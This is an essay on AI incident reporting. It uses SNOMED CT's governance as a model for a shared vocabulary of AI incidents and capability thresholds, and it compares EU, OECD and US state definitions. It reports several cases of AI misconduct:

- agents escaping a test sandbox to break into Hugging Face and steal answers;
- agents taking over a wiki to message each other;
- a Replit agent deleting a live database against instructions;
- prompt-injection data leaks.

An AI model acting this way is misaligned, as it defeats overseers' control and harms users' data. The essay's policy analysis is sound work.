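# SNOMED CT's multinational governance as a precedent for a shared vocabulary of AI incidents and dangerous capabilities

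## What SNOMED CT is and why AI reporting needs shared terms

SNOMED CT is a clinical terminology, a set of medical concepts that each have a fixed meaning and a permanent code number. Doctors, nurses and laboratories use it to record what they find in a patient and what they do about it. In December 2025 its international release held over 378,000 concepts, 1.39 million descriptions and 1.33 million relationships, according to Lee, Minshall and Lau's *A harmonized SNOMED Clinical Terms components quality assurance framework* (2026). Health services in more than eighty countries use SNOMED CT. SNOMED International, which has owned it since 2007, describes itself in *The Organization Behind SNOMED CT* as a not-for-profit association of national members.

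AI has no counterpart to SNOMED CT. Developers (the companies that train AI models, also called labs), public databases and regulators each describe AI failures in their own terms. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) compared the frameworks of regulators and independent groups and found them inconsistent in how they define, classify, monitor and report incidents, which makes incidents hard to compare. SNOMED CT is worth studying as a precedent because its owners have had to maintain one vocabulary across countries with different laws, languages and health systems, and have done so long enough for problems to become visible.

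### A terminology and a classification

Health services code the same illness with a terminology when they want a full record of one patient, and with a classification when they want to count patients. A classification is a set of categories that usually don't overlap. The main one for diseases is the World Health Organization's International Classification of Diseases (ICD). Hospitals in England's National Health Service (NHS) use its tenth version, ICD-10, which has about 18,000 codes.

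The NHS guide *Building healthcare software* illustrates the difference with two diagnoses. One is congestive heart failure, stage B, due to ischemic cardiomyopathy (heart muscle weakened by a poor blood supply), which has the SNOMED CT code 15629591000119103. The other is acute on chronic right-sided congestive heart failure (a sudden worsening of a long-standing condition), which has the code 16838951000119100. In ICD-10 both become I50.0, congestive heart failure. The distinction matters to a cardiologist but not to a statistician counting cases of heart failure. The NHS estimates that a single episode of care might produce three or four classification codes and dozens or hundreds of terminology codes.

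Chute explains in *The rendering of human phenotype and rare diseases in ICD-11* (2018) that for a classification's totals to add up, its categories must not overlap and every case must fit in one of them. Stomach cancer is both a cancer and a disease of the digestive system, but most versions of ICD file it under cancer alone, because otherwise a single death would be counted twice and the percentages would exceed 100. The choice of category is somewhat arbitrary. Chute says tradition mostly settles it, since statisticians don't want a trend to change only because a disease was reclassified. Because every case needs a category, a classification must also include leftover categories such as "not elsewhere classified". Neither rule applies to SNOMED CT, where one concept may belong under several broader ones.

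In the NHS, clinicians record SNOMED CT codes during care. Software, or a trained clinical coder in harder cases, then uses a published map to convert them to ICD-10 codes. The map works in only one direction because two kinds of heart failure, for example, can both become I50.0, and nobody can tell from that code which kind the clinician recorded.

### One concept taken apart

SNOMED CT gives the concept that most people call a heart attack the identifier 22298006. According to SNOMED International's *SNOMED CT Logical Model*, the digits have no human-readable meaning and serve only to identify one clinical concept.

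SNOMED CT attaches words to each concept as descriptions. Every concept has an unambiguous but rather stiff fully specified name, here "Myocardial infarction (disorder)", and usually some synonyms that people would say or type. A commercial code lookup, Find-A-Code's *Myocardial infarction 22298006*, lists "heart attack", "cardiac infarction" and "infarction of heart" among them. Two concepts may share a synonym, so software has to store the concept's number and treat the word as a label. Translators also work by adding descriptions, so a Swedish doctor who picks "lungsjukdom" and an English one who picks "pulmonary disease" both record 19829001, disorder of lung.

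Relationships define a concept by linking it to other concepts. SNOMED International's *Knowledge Representation* gives three for myocardial infarction. It is a disease (64572001). Its finding site, the part of the body it affects, is the myocardium, or heart muscle (74281007). Its associated morphology, the kind of damage, is an infarct (55641003), meaning tissue that has died from lack of blood. The definition omits crushing chest pain, which many but not all patients have, because a SNOMED CT definition includes only what is true of every case.

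The "is a" relationships form the hierarchy. Editors state some of them by hand, and software then uses the definitions to work out where each concept belongs, which Lee and colleagues say can place it more accurately. That is presumably why Find-A-Code shows two parents for heart attack that are much closer than "disease": ischemic heart disease and myocardial necrosis (death of heart muscle). A researcher who searches records for either parent will therefore find the heart attacks without having to list every subtype.

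The College of American Pathologists and the NHS released SNOMED CT in 2002 by merging two earlier terminologies. The College had published a nomenclature of pathology in 1965 and expanded it over the next decades into SNOMED RT, which *Forty years of SNOMED* (Cornet and de Keizer, 2008) dates to 2000. The NHS had Clinical Terms Version 3, which was built mainly for primary care, according to *Navigating data standards in public health*.

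Adoption of SNOMED CT ran well ahead of evidence that it helped. Cornet and de Keizer reviewed 250 papers on the SNOMED family published up to June 2006. Of the 129 that evaluated it, 104 assessed technical performance, such as whether it covered the terms people needed, and only 25 assessed whether it brought any benefit. That count is old, and Lee and colleagues cite reviews that found 184 studies of SNOMED CT from 2013 to 2020, compared with 52 from the previous twelve years. The early record is still a reason not to expect quick benefits from a shared vocabulary.

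SNOMED International's *Executive Summary* sets out the rules under which countries can add to SNOMED CT. Only SNOMED International may change the core content, which every member country receives as the International Edition. A member country can add its own content, called a national extension, which it maintains itself. The International Edition and a country's extension together make up its national edition. In the 2023 UK edition, local codes outnumbered shared ones. The NHS counted 357,000 shared codes, 35,000 British clinical codes and 378,000 British codes for drugs and appliances.

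### What AI reporting would have to share

Each developer sees only its own failures and test results. To learn whether a kind of failure is becoming more common, or whether models in general are getting closer to a dangerous ability, somebody has to combine records from many developers and countries. The combined records are meaningful only if each term means the same thing in all of them. In AI, schemes that sort incidents, risks or harms into categories are usually called taxonomies. Sidhu and colleagues argue that a taxonomy's design determines how far anyone can combine incident records across systems, jurisdictions and years.

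AI reporting is currently far from that. *FLARE-AI* (2026), which presents a tool for reporting flaws in AI systems, lists 15 existing reporting systems and finds that such systems vary substantially in what they accept and how they sort it. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm and near harm, hosts several taxonomies, but nobody has applied any of them to the whole database. The MIT AI Incident Tracker does sort those records by cause and area of risk, but its makers do this by annotating the records again, as *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) notes.

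A shared vocabulary for AI could name incident types, failure modes or dangerous capabilities, which are easy to confuse. Suppose that a company's AI agent, a model that acts through email and other software, reads a web page in which someone has hidden an instruction, and follows it, sending a customer's medical file to a stranger. The incident type is a breach of privacy. The failure mode, meaning the cause, is what security researchers call indirect prompt injection, in which the agent treats text it is reading as an instruction. We can't tell from either label whether the model has a dangerous capability, meaning an ability that could enable severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, because even a fairly weak model can leak a file.

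Schemes for classifying AI incidents mostly sort them by harm. The scheme from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) separates tangible harm (observable injury, loss or damage) from intangible harm. The MIT AI Risk Repository groups risks into seven domains and 24 subdomains.

For failure modes, *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (2022) proposes linking a system's purpose, the technology it used and the technical fault that made it misbehave. Annotators mark each label "known" or "potential", which seems wise because they usually have little information. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), public databases lack the activity logs, system details and information about tools that an investigator would want. People outside the company may therefore be unable to tell whether a shared term for a cause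 applies, which would make the term much less useful.

Names for failure modes could also be used in testing, because testers look before release for the same faults that databases record afterwards. *The Agent Incident Registry* describes AgentDojo, an agent test suite that has 629 security cases and checks what the agent actually changed in a simulated environment. If testers and database editors used the same names, they could fairly easily see which real failures the tests miss.

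Reports of dangerous capabilities come from tests, often before anyone has been harmed, and two reports can use the same words for different things. Two developers may both write that a model gives little help towards a biological weapon when one had a novice in mind and the other a trained virologist with a laboratory. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, argues that such assumptions routinely go unstated and wants developers to specify six attributes of the imagined attacker before they test, including prior knowledge, money and time. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, notes that some reports give results only for models with safeguards in place, which makes the models look less dangerous than they might be if someone bypassed the safeguards.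 A shared term for a capability would therefore need to include the test conditions in its definition, much as the definition of myocardial infarction includes a site and a kind of damage.

AI may not need one scheme for everything, and Sidhu and colleagues doubt that it does. They think conflicting definitions cause real friction, because a definition determines what a company must report. Several taxonomies may still be useful, since people use a taxonomy of causes and a taxonomy of harms to answer different questions. Judging by medicine, a field can have both this variety and a common vocabulary. The designers of ICD-11, the successor to ICD-10, built one large network in which a disease may have several parents. *Overview of ICD-11 architecture and structure* explains that they can derive separate single-parent lists from it, such as one for statistics on death and illness, another for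 primary care and another for dermatology. AI databases could likewise keep their own categories for counting, provided that they first recorded events in common and more detailed terms. They couldn't recover that detail from the categories later, just as nobody can recover a diagnosis from I50.0.

Detail should also stay useful longer than categories do. Sidhu and colleagues observe that a technology-based taxonomy designed before the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other". A leftover category that large would make the statistics much less useful.

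The tool in *FLARE-AI* shows how easily a common scheme could split into incompatible versions. Its makers publish the code openly and let anyone who adopts it add failure modes or replace the taxonomy. Additions need not make reports harder to pool if everyone can still recognise the shared part, but replacing the taxonomy does, unless somebody maps the new one back to the old one. SNOMED CT's members may also make additions, but they may not replace the core.

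Anyone building such a vocabulary for AI would first have to survey how existing definitions of incidents and capabilities differ. The vocabulary would need an owner, with rules on who votes and who pays. The owner would have to define terms, publish versions, retire terms that work badly, decide what countries and companies may add for themselves, and map the vocabulary to existing standards. People reading the same report would have to choose the same code, and *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) identifies variation between annotators as a difficulty with the CSET harm taxonomy. Rival developers would also have to keep using the vocabulary, even though they have their own reasons for describing a failure one way rather than another.

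## How definitions of AI incidents differ

Public databases, legislators and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) have all defined "AI incident" or a similar term. Their definitions differ most on whether harm must already have happened.

The AI Incident Database has the loosest definition, accepting any alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that implicates an AI system. The AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) Repository, a public collection, also accepts potential harm. Its definition, which Sidhu and colleagues compare with the others, adds that the event must be sudden and must become public. The requirement that events become public suits a collection of public reports, but a regulator who receives confidential reports couldn't use it. The requirement that they be sudden would probably exclude a hiring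 system that disadvantages women gradually over several years.

The OECD's 2024 definition of an AI incident requires actual harm. The development, use or malfunction of an AI system must directly or indirectly harm people's health; disrupt critical infrastructure; breach human rights or laws protecting fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights; or harm property, communities or the environment. The OECD calls a potential harm a hazard. Its common reporting framework, which has 29 criteria, uses the same definition.

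The EU's AI Act defines only a "serious incident". Its list of harms resembles the OECD's, but it counts harm to health or property only if the harm is serious, and a disruption of critical infrastructure only if it is both serious and irreversible. If a faulty AI controller cut off a town's water for an afternoon and nobody fell ill, the event would fit the OECD's definition but probably not the Act's. The European Commission (2025) says in draft guidance that it seeks to align incident monitoring with the OECD's framework wherever possible, but guidance can't change the Act's wording.

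California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable ("frontier") models, uses the term "critical safety incident" and gives it four categories. Three require harm:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or removal, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury

The remaining category covers a model that deceives its own developer to evade controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially increased catastrophic risk, but no one has to be hurt. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). New York's RAISE Act originally had its own threshold, but legislators amended it to adopt California's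 definition, which Illinois's SB 315 also uses.

The number of recorded incidents depends heavily on whether a definition includes potential harm or only actual harm. *The Agent Incident Registry* lists 487 publicly disclosed events involving AI agents, of which only 184 caused real harm. A regulator that counted only actual harm would miss the other 303. In 280 of those, researchers demonstrated a weakness or reported one to the company responsible, so most were not narrowly avoided accidents. In June 2025, for example, researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data, and nobody documented harm to a customer.

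The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI defines a near miss as "a situation in which a serious incident could have, but ultimately did not, materialise". Read literally, that covers both the Copilot demonstration and a real attack that failed by luck. The registry's editors avoid treating the two alike by recording whether harm occurred separately from how the event came to light, which seems the better model for a shared vocabulary.

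### Two reporting systems in the EU

Article 73 of the AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to report serious incidents to the national authority where the incident happened. They must report an incident within 15 days of learning of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement of EU law.

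It is unclear whether anyone has to report incidents under Article 73 yet. In July 2026 an EU law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act and postponed many of its rules for high-risk systems. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, the amendments left unchanged any date they didn't specifically address, so Article 73 formally took effect on 2 August 2026. But under the amended *Article 113*, the postponed rules include most of Article 6, which determines what counts as a high-risk system. Those rules start on 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that the EU already regulates. Until those dates, a company could plausibly argue that it has no high-risk systems to report on.

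The guidance is also late. The Act required the Commission to issue it by 2 August 2025, but the Commission published a draft that September, which still appears to be the latest text. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* expected a final version to apply from August 2026. The accompanying reporting template, the European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), is numbered version 1.0.0 and lets a company mark its report as initial, follow-up or final.

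Developers of the most capable general-purpose models report to the Commission's AI Office under a separate provision, Article 55. The draft guidance doesn't cover these reports. The Commission published a template for them on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* adds that the Commission said filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

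Article 55 requires developers to report "without undue delay" but sets no specific deadline. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show how they comply, sets the same deadlines as Article 73 for incidents involving infrastructure, deaths or other serious harm, and adds a five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches. Signatories must include near-miss data in a report when it seems connected to a serious incident, but they don't have to file a report for a near miss alone.

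Who receives an incident report can depend on whether the system's provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. If it did, the report goes to the AI Office, which has had exclusive supervision of such systems since July. If another company builds a similar high-risk product on the same model, its reports will normally go to a national authority.

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) notes that nobody has a mandate to consolidate or publish the two sets of reports. Article 73 requires national authorities to notify the Commission of every serious incident they learn of, so the Commission could probably combine the reports anyway, although it would have to match two templates.

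### A theft of model weights

Suppose hackers break into a frontier developer's servers and copy a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with the weights can run the model and try to remove its safeguards. The developer discovers the theft within a day. The thieves haven't used the model, as far as anybody knows, and nobody has been hurt.

| Regime | Must harm have happened? | Does the theft count? |
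|---|---|---|
| OECD definition | Yes; potential harm is a hazard | Probably not as an incident; perhaps as a hazard |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Yes | No, unless the theft affects a high-risk system and the loss counts as serious harm to property |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Yes under the Act; the Code adds cybersecurity breaches | Yes for signatories, within five days |
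| California's SB 53 | Yes in three of four categories | No; the clause on weights requires death or bodily injury |
| New York's RAISE Act as amended | Same as California | No |
| AI Incident Database | No | Probably, as a near harm |
| AIAAIC Repository | No | Yes, once the theft becomes public |

Among the legal regimes, only the EU's Code clearly calls for a report, but the legal basis for that requirement is less secure than its five-day deadline suggests. The Code defines the exfiltration of weights to include access or transfer by any unauthorised actor, so its drafters evidently meant to cover theft by outsiders. But under the Code's glossary, the AI Act's definitions prevail over competing readings, and the Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't mention cybersecurity breaches. The Act's *Recital 115* also treats theft as something to protect a model against, and ties reporting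 to incidents caused by the model's development or use. A developer that didn't want to report could therefore argue that its model was the target of the break-in and caused nothing, though this argument might fail because the weights are valuable property.

Arnold and Llerena want theft of model weights and loss of control to be reportable even without harm. The case seems strong for theft. Once stolen weights have helped to injure someone, a report comes too late to serve as a warning, and investigators may never trace the injury to the stolen copy. General cybersecurity laws might require the developer to report the break-in anyway, but that report could go to a different authority under a different name.

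### Two cases from 2026

In July 2026, agents built on two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, escaped the isolated environment where OpenAI was testing the models' hacking abilities. They broke into Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets, to steal the test's answers. The agents injured nobody, which rules out three of California's four incident categories.

Arnold and Llerena find it unclear whether the event meets each condition of the deception category. Taking a forbidden route to the answers might be deception, or it might be a model using every means available, and the public doesn't know whether the agents tried to hide what they did. OpenAI designed the test to draw out hacking skills, but apparently not an attack on a real company. The hardest condition to meet is that the event demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena object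 that a report is meant to start an investigation, but a company would often need to investigate first to settle these questions.

European lawyers disagree about whether the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident had to be reported under the AI Act. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, consider it reportable but warn that future incidents may not be. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, thinks it probably falls outside the reporting rules because the Act exempts testing before a product reaches the market. That exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and MLex (2026) reports that nobody is sure how it applies when a model breaks out of a contained test and affects real systems. OpenAI informed the AI Office, so the dispute had little practical effect this time.

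OpenAI's agents also took over a disused German-language wiki for two months and exchanged messages there in about 18,000 posts. OpenAI called this misalignment and filed a report with the Commission. According to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, nobody has shown measurable harm or said which obligation the company filed under. TNW points out that no obvious deadline applies when a model behaves in unintended ways but causes no concrete damage. None of the legal definitions clearly covers such an event, although it is the kind of early sign a regulator would want to know about.

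### How many incidents one event makes

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents had happened. The companies could answer honestly and still give figures that nobody can compare. For example, the wiki takeover could count as one incident or as one for each agent involved.

The two best-known public sources count AI incidents differently. The AI Incident Database groups all reports about an event under one incident. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the database held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports in October 2025. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor clusters news stories and records each cluster as either an incident or a hazard. The same near miss can therefore count as an incident in the database and a hazard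 in the OECD's monitor. The database also takes submissions from the public, while the OECD follows reputable news media, so an event may appear in only one of them.

One database entry can also represent far more harm than another. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to search the AI Incident Database for conversations in which chatbots had encouraged suicide or self-harm among US users, or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. They estimated that these entries described two conversations in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Six of the 2025 entries concerned individual people and three concerned safety tests. The other three were composite accounts, one of them based on a statement by OpenAI about its users, and presumably contributed nearly all of the 2025 estimate.

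Neither rise shows that chatbots became more dangerous. Both Mengesha and Abraham and their colleagues stress that the count also goes up when more people use a system or journalists take more interest in it.

SNOMED CT offers little help in deciding what counts as one AI incident. A clinical record normally belongs to one patient, so a thousand cases of flu produce a thousand records without anyone having to define a case. AI incidents have no natural unit like this, so a shared vocabulary would need a written counting rule. *The Agent Incident Registry*, whose curators started with 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates, has a rule that looks workable. A hacking campaign gets one record however many targets it hits. A weakness and a later attack that exploits it get separate records only if the attack has its own source and raises a separate question of actual harm. The number of people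 affected would then need its own field, or large and small incidents would count the same.

### Taxonomies of harm and cause

Once an event has qualified as an incident, people classify it with a taxonomy, and the main taxonomies cover different aspects of incidents. The harm taxonomy from Georgetown's CSET separates harm that has occurred from harm that may yet occur, and has categories such as physical health, financial loss and human-rights violations. GMF (Goals, Methods and Failures), described earlier, classifies incidents by their technical causes.

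The MIT AI Risk Repository has two taxonomies. Its causal taxonomy classifies an event by whether a human or an AI caused it, whether they did so intentionally, and whether it happened before or after deployment. Its domain taxonomy sorts events by area of risk.

In July 2025, a coding agent on Replit, a programming platform, reportedly deleted a live database after users had repeatedly told it to change nothing. The schemes' labels for this incident would be compatible, and each would record something the others leave out. A CSET annotator would presumably record tangible harm, since the data was actually deleted. A GMF annotator would record software development as the goal and a language model as the method, but could only guess at the technical fault and would mark it "potential". Under MIT's causal taxonomy, the AI acted after deployment. Whether it acted intentionally is harder to say,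 because the agent issued the deletion command but nobody wanted the result.

Sidhu and colleagues found that none of these taxonomies covers the whole AI Incident Database, but this presumably holds only for the labels that the database itself displays or those that people have assigned. Abraham and colleagues write that a tool built on a language model had classified all 1,200 incidents by both MIT taxonomies. Full coverage evidently takes little effort now if machine-made labels are good enough.

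### One definition and many taxonomies

Sidhu and colleagues say that regulators must eventually reconcile conflicting definitions, which determine companies' obligations, but that taxonomies can coexist. The Replit case supports their claim about taxonomies. They are not fully settled on definitions, though, since they also list whether to standardise at all as an open problem.

Definitions and categories are hard to separate in law, because the categories carry obligations too. Under Article 73, a company has two, ten or fifteen days to report an incident, depending on the kind of harm, so it has to classify the incident before it knows its deadline. SB 53 defines an incident by listing four categories. If EU and California regulators classified the same event differently, the company would face the same friction that Sidhu and colleagues attribute to definitions. Several taxonomies can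 coexist in a research database, but categories that trigger a legal duty would need to be reconciled along with the definitions.

Taxonomies can also use the same word with different meanings. CSET requires tangible harm to be observable, whereas the AI Incident Database accepts alleged harm. A researcher who pooled records marked "harm" from both would mix observable harms with ones that are only alleged.

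The laws may not need a common threshold. Arnold and Llerena argue that short, simple reports can reasonably cover many kinds of event, but that demanding reports should be reserved for the worst. They also expect the proper scope of reporting to change as governments learn more, and want regulators to be able to adjust it. Writing a single threshold into every law would make that harder. California, New York and Illinois have already reconciled their definitions by copying. Developers there benefit from facing one definition instead of three, but all three states now have the same gap for stolen model weights.

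In public health, countries differ over which diseases doctors must report, and how fast, but agree on what measles is. An AI vocabulary could likewise define the events themselves, such as the theft of model weights, an escape from a test environment or a failed attack, and record any resulting harm separately. Each legislature would then decide which events companies must report and by when. California could keep its requirement of death or injury, and its records would still be comparable with Europe's for the events that both cover.

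This would work best for events that people can describe without much interpretation. Investigators can usually establish whether someone copied a file, for example, but "deception" and "loss of control" are much harder to establish. In the argument over the Hugging Face break-in, lawyers who accepted the same facts could still disagree about whether either term applied. A legislature can't leave the definitions of these terms to the vocabulary and choose only a threshold, because most of the dispute is about what the terms mean.

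## How developers and evaluators define dangerous capabilities

Incident definitions describe events that have happened, but AI developers also need terms for what a model could do, or help someone do, before it has harmed anyone. They publish these terms in voluntary safety frameworks, along with capability thresholds, the levels at which they promise to add safeguards. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind worry about much the same dangers, yet a model could cross one company's threshold for biological weapons but not another's.

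### Thresholds at three developers

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, for automated research, and for misaligned AI (systems that pursue goals nobody intended) in high-stakes settings. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks biological and chemical threats, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, with a High and a Critical level for each. The thresholds in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025, called critical capability levels, cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research, among other things. OpenAI and Google may have revised their wording since.

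| Framework | Biological weapons | AI that automates AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | *Non-novel weapons:* significantly helps people with a basic technical background to make or obtain a potentially catastrophic weapon and deploy it. *Novel weapons:* replaces the scarce experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new one | Could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five; or the pace of AI progress doubles, or Anthropic expects it to, plausibly because of automation |
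| OpenAI, April 2025 | *High:* gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. *Critical:* enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without people | *High:* equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. *Critical:* a superhuman research agent, or a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
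| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | *Uplift level 1:* helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | *Acceleration level 1:* has sped up AI progress substantially compared with historical rates. *Automation level 1:* can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost |

The thresholds for biological weapons differ in who the model helps and what it helps them do. Anthropic's example of a basic technical background is an undergraduate science degree, and OpenAI's novice is similar. But Anthropic requires that the model help with both creating and deploying the weapon, whereas OpenAI's High level requires only help with creating it. A model that could help a biology graduate grow a pathogen but not spread it might meet OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's. Google describes people by their resources instead of their training,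 so it's hard to say how a rich group without a biologist would compare with the people Anthropic and OpenAI describe.

The companies also measure the help against different baselines. OpenAI compares it with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic gives no baseline year for non-novel weapons, but for novel ones its baseline is a hypothetical world that has only the best AI models of 2023. A fixed year matters because a company that compared each model only with the previous one might find every increase small, even if the total increase was large.

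OpenAI's Critical level and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons mean nearly the same thing. Anthropic's threshold describes a model that could take the place of a world-leading specialist, one of perhaps a few hundred, whom a team with recent PhDs and millions of dollars would otherwise have to recruit. The weapon must have the potential to do at least as much damage as COVID-19. OpenAI's level describes a model that could help an expert develop something comparable to a new agent in the US government's most dangerous class. The two companies could still judge the same model differently, because a model might be able to help an expert without being able to replace one.

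For AI research, OpenAI's High level is far below Anthropic's threshold. A model that gave every researcher a good engineering assistant would reach High but not Anthropic's threshold, because Anthropic would still need its research staff. The speed-up in OpenAI's Critical level is roughly fivefold, while Anthropic's is a doubling. If AI tripled the pace of progress, it would therefore meet Anthropic's threshold but not, on speed alone, OpenAI's Critical level. Google's "automation level 1" is close to Anthropic's clause about replacing its researchers, but it allows much less extra cost.

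Anthropic uses "doubling" to mean that one year brings as much progress as two years would at the normal pace. If computing power and algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, their combined effect is equivalent to a ninefold increase in scale. At double the pace, a year would bring two ninefold increases, or 81-fold in total. Doubling every researcher's productivity wouldn't necessarily count, because twice the input may not produce twice the progress.

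### How one threshold changed

Anthropic reached this definition after several revisions. It introduced a threshold for AI research in October 2024, then split it in March 2025 into one threshold for automating entry-level research and another for dramatically accelerating progress. The February 2026 version referred to compressing two years of progress into one. Anthropic (2026) explains in its public changelog that readers could have taken this to mean doubling researchers' productivity, so it ruled out that reading in April.

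In July, Anthropic also specified that the threshold would not be met if AI progress was steady or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools. It reasoned that such a trend might simply continue, whereas it wants to catch the start of a runaway acceleration. The company concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

These changes make it harder to compare even reports from the same company. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists revisions made since the previous report to the thresholds for AI research and novel weapons. A reader who found different verdicts in the two reports would have to check whether the models had changed or only the definition.

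Anthropic has also changed what it promises to do at a threshold. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that the company now separates its own commitments from its recommendations for the industry. At its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic commits to keep at least its existing protections, including classifiers that screen for dangerous requests. It also recommends that developers make a strong argument that catastrophic harm won't become significantly more likely, but it no longer unconditionally promises to make that argument itself. Because such commitments can change, a shared term for a capability should leave out the safeguards a developer attaches to it, just as a shared term for an incident can leave out the duty to report it.

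### The EU's systemic risks and AILuminate's hazards

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires all signatories to always assess four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. These would make reasonable headings for a shared vocabulary, but signatories set their own levels of acceptable risk under each. Automated AI research isn't one of the four, so someone would have to decide whether it belongs under loss of control or needs its own heading.

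AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, has 12 hazard categories, including violent crime, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, hate, defamation and privacy. Only one, indiscriminate weapons, clearly overlaps with the developers' thresholds for biological weapons.

AILuminate's testers send prompts to an AI system and grade whether the answers are safe, so the benchmark doesn't directly measure what the system can do. A model that could explain how to make a pathogen but reliably refused would do well. Anthropic might still place that model above its threshold, because someone could get around the refusals or steal the weights. A weak model that readily gave useless instructions would do badly on the benchmark while posing little danger. A vocabulary that used "biological weapons" for both results would mix what models can do with how they respond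 to prompts.

### Why a capability is harder to define than a disease

A model's capability depends partly on the tester, whereas a heart attack kills heart muscle whether or not a doctor detects it. A model may fail a task when asked once but succeed when it can search the web, run software or try a hundred times. A finding that a model can't do a task therefore means little without a description of how hard the testers tried to get it to succeed.

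In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or having it answer several times and keeping the best attempt. It thought it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated its models. Still, a tester who used both techniques could have reported stronger capabilities under the same label.

The comparison group also matters, as Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.7 show. Anthropic tracks overall progress with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI created to combine many benchmarks into one score per model. Through Claude Opus 4.6, the line Anthropic fitted to its eight best models rose by about 13.6 points a year. Opus 4.7 scored 1.0 point above that line, within the margin of error, while Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above it, about five months ahead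 of the trend.

Progress appears to have accelerated when judged by Mythos Preview alone, but not when judged by Opus 4.7 alone. Anthropic left Opus 4.7 out of its calculation of acceleration because the earlier Mythos Preview had already scored higher. That rule is sensible for tracking the frontier, but another developer could choose a different one. Outsiders also can't easily check the scores. According to the profile *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's scores come mostly from internal benchmarks and aren't directly comparable with Epoch's public scores.

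By November 2026, it was unclear even what the threshold for AI research applied to. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two documents that Anthropic dated a day apart. In its report on the abilities and risks of Claude Mythos 5.2, known as a system card, the company wrote that it didn't think the model had met the threshold, but that it was uncertain. In an amended share prospectus, it said that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

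As Zinner points out, both statements can be true, because the system card concerns a single model and the prospectus concerns the company's research as a whole. But a database with one field for "AI research threshold met" would have to record both yes and no. A shared vocabulary would need separate concepts for what a model can do and how fast a developer's research is progressing.

Government AI institutes have found that agreeing on a test doesn't guarantee that people will interpret its results the same way. Singapore's AI Safety Institute led a joint exercise with Japan, Britain, Kenya and others, in which the participants tested two open-weight models in ten languages, using more than 6,000 translated prompts in five categories of harm, including privacy and violent crime. Although the participants shared these categories, the reliability of the grading varied between human reviewers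 and the language models used as judges, and the participants concluded that annotators needed clearer guidelines.

### The dispute over perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a common metric that avoids many of these judgements. Its chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Pachocki also wanted perplexity to inform shared safety standards.

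A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. For a text of N tokens, the log-perplexity is

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ log p(actual token | preceding tokens)

Researchers also call this figure loss, and a lower loss means better prediction. They measure it after pretraining, when a model learns to predict text, and before reinforcement learning, when developers reward the model for doing tasks well.

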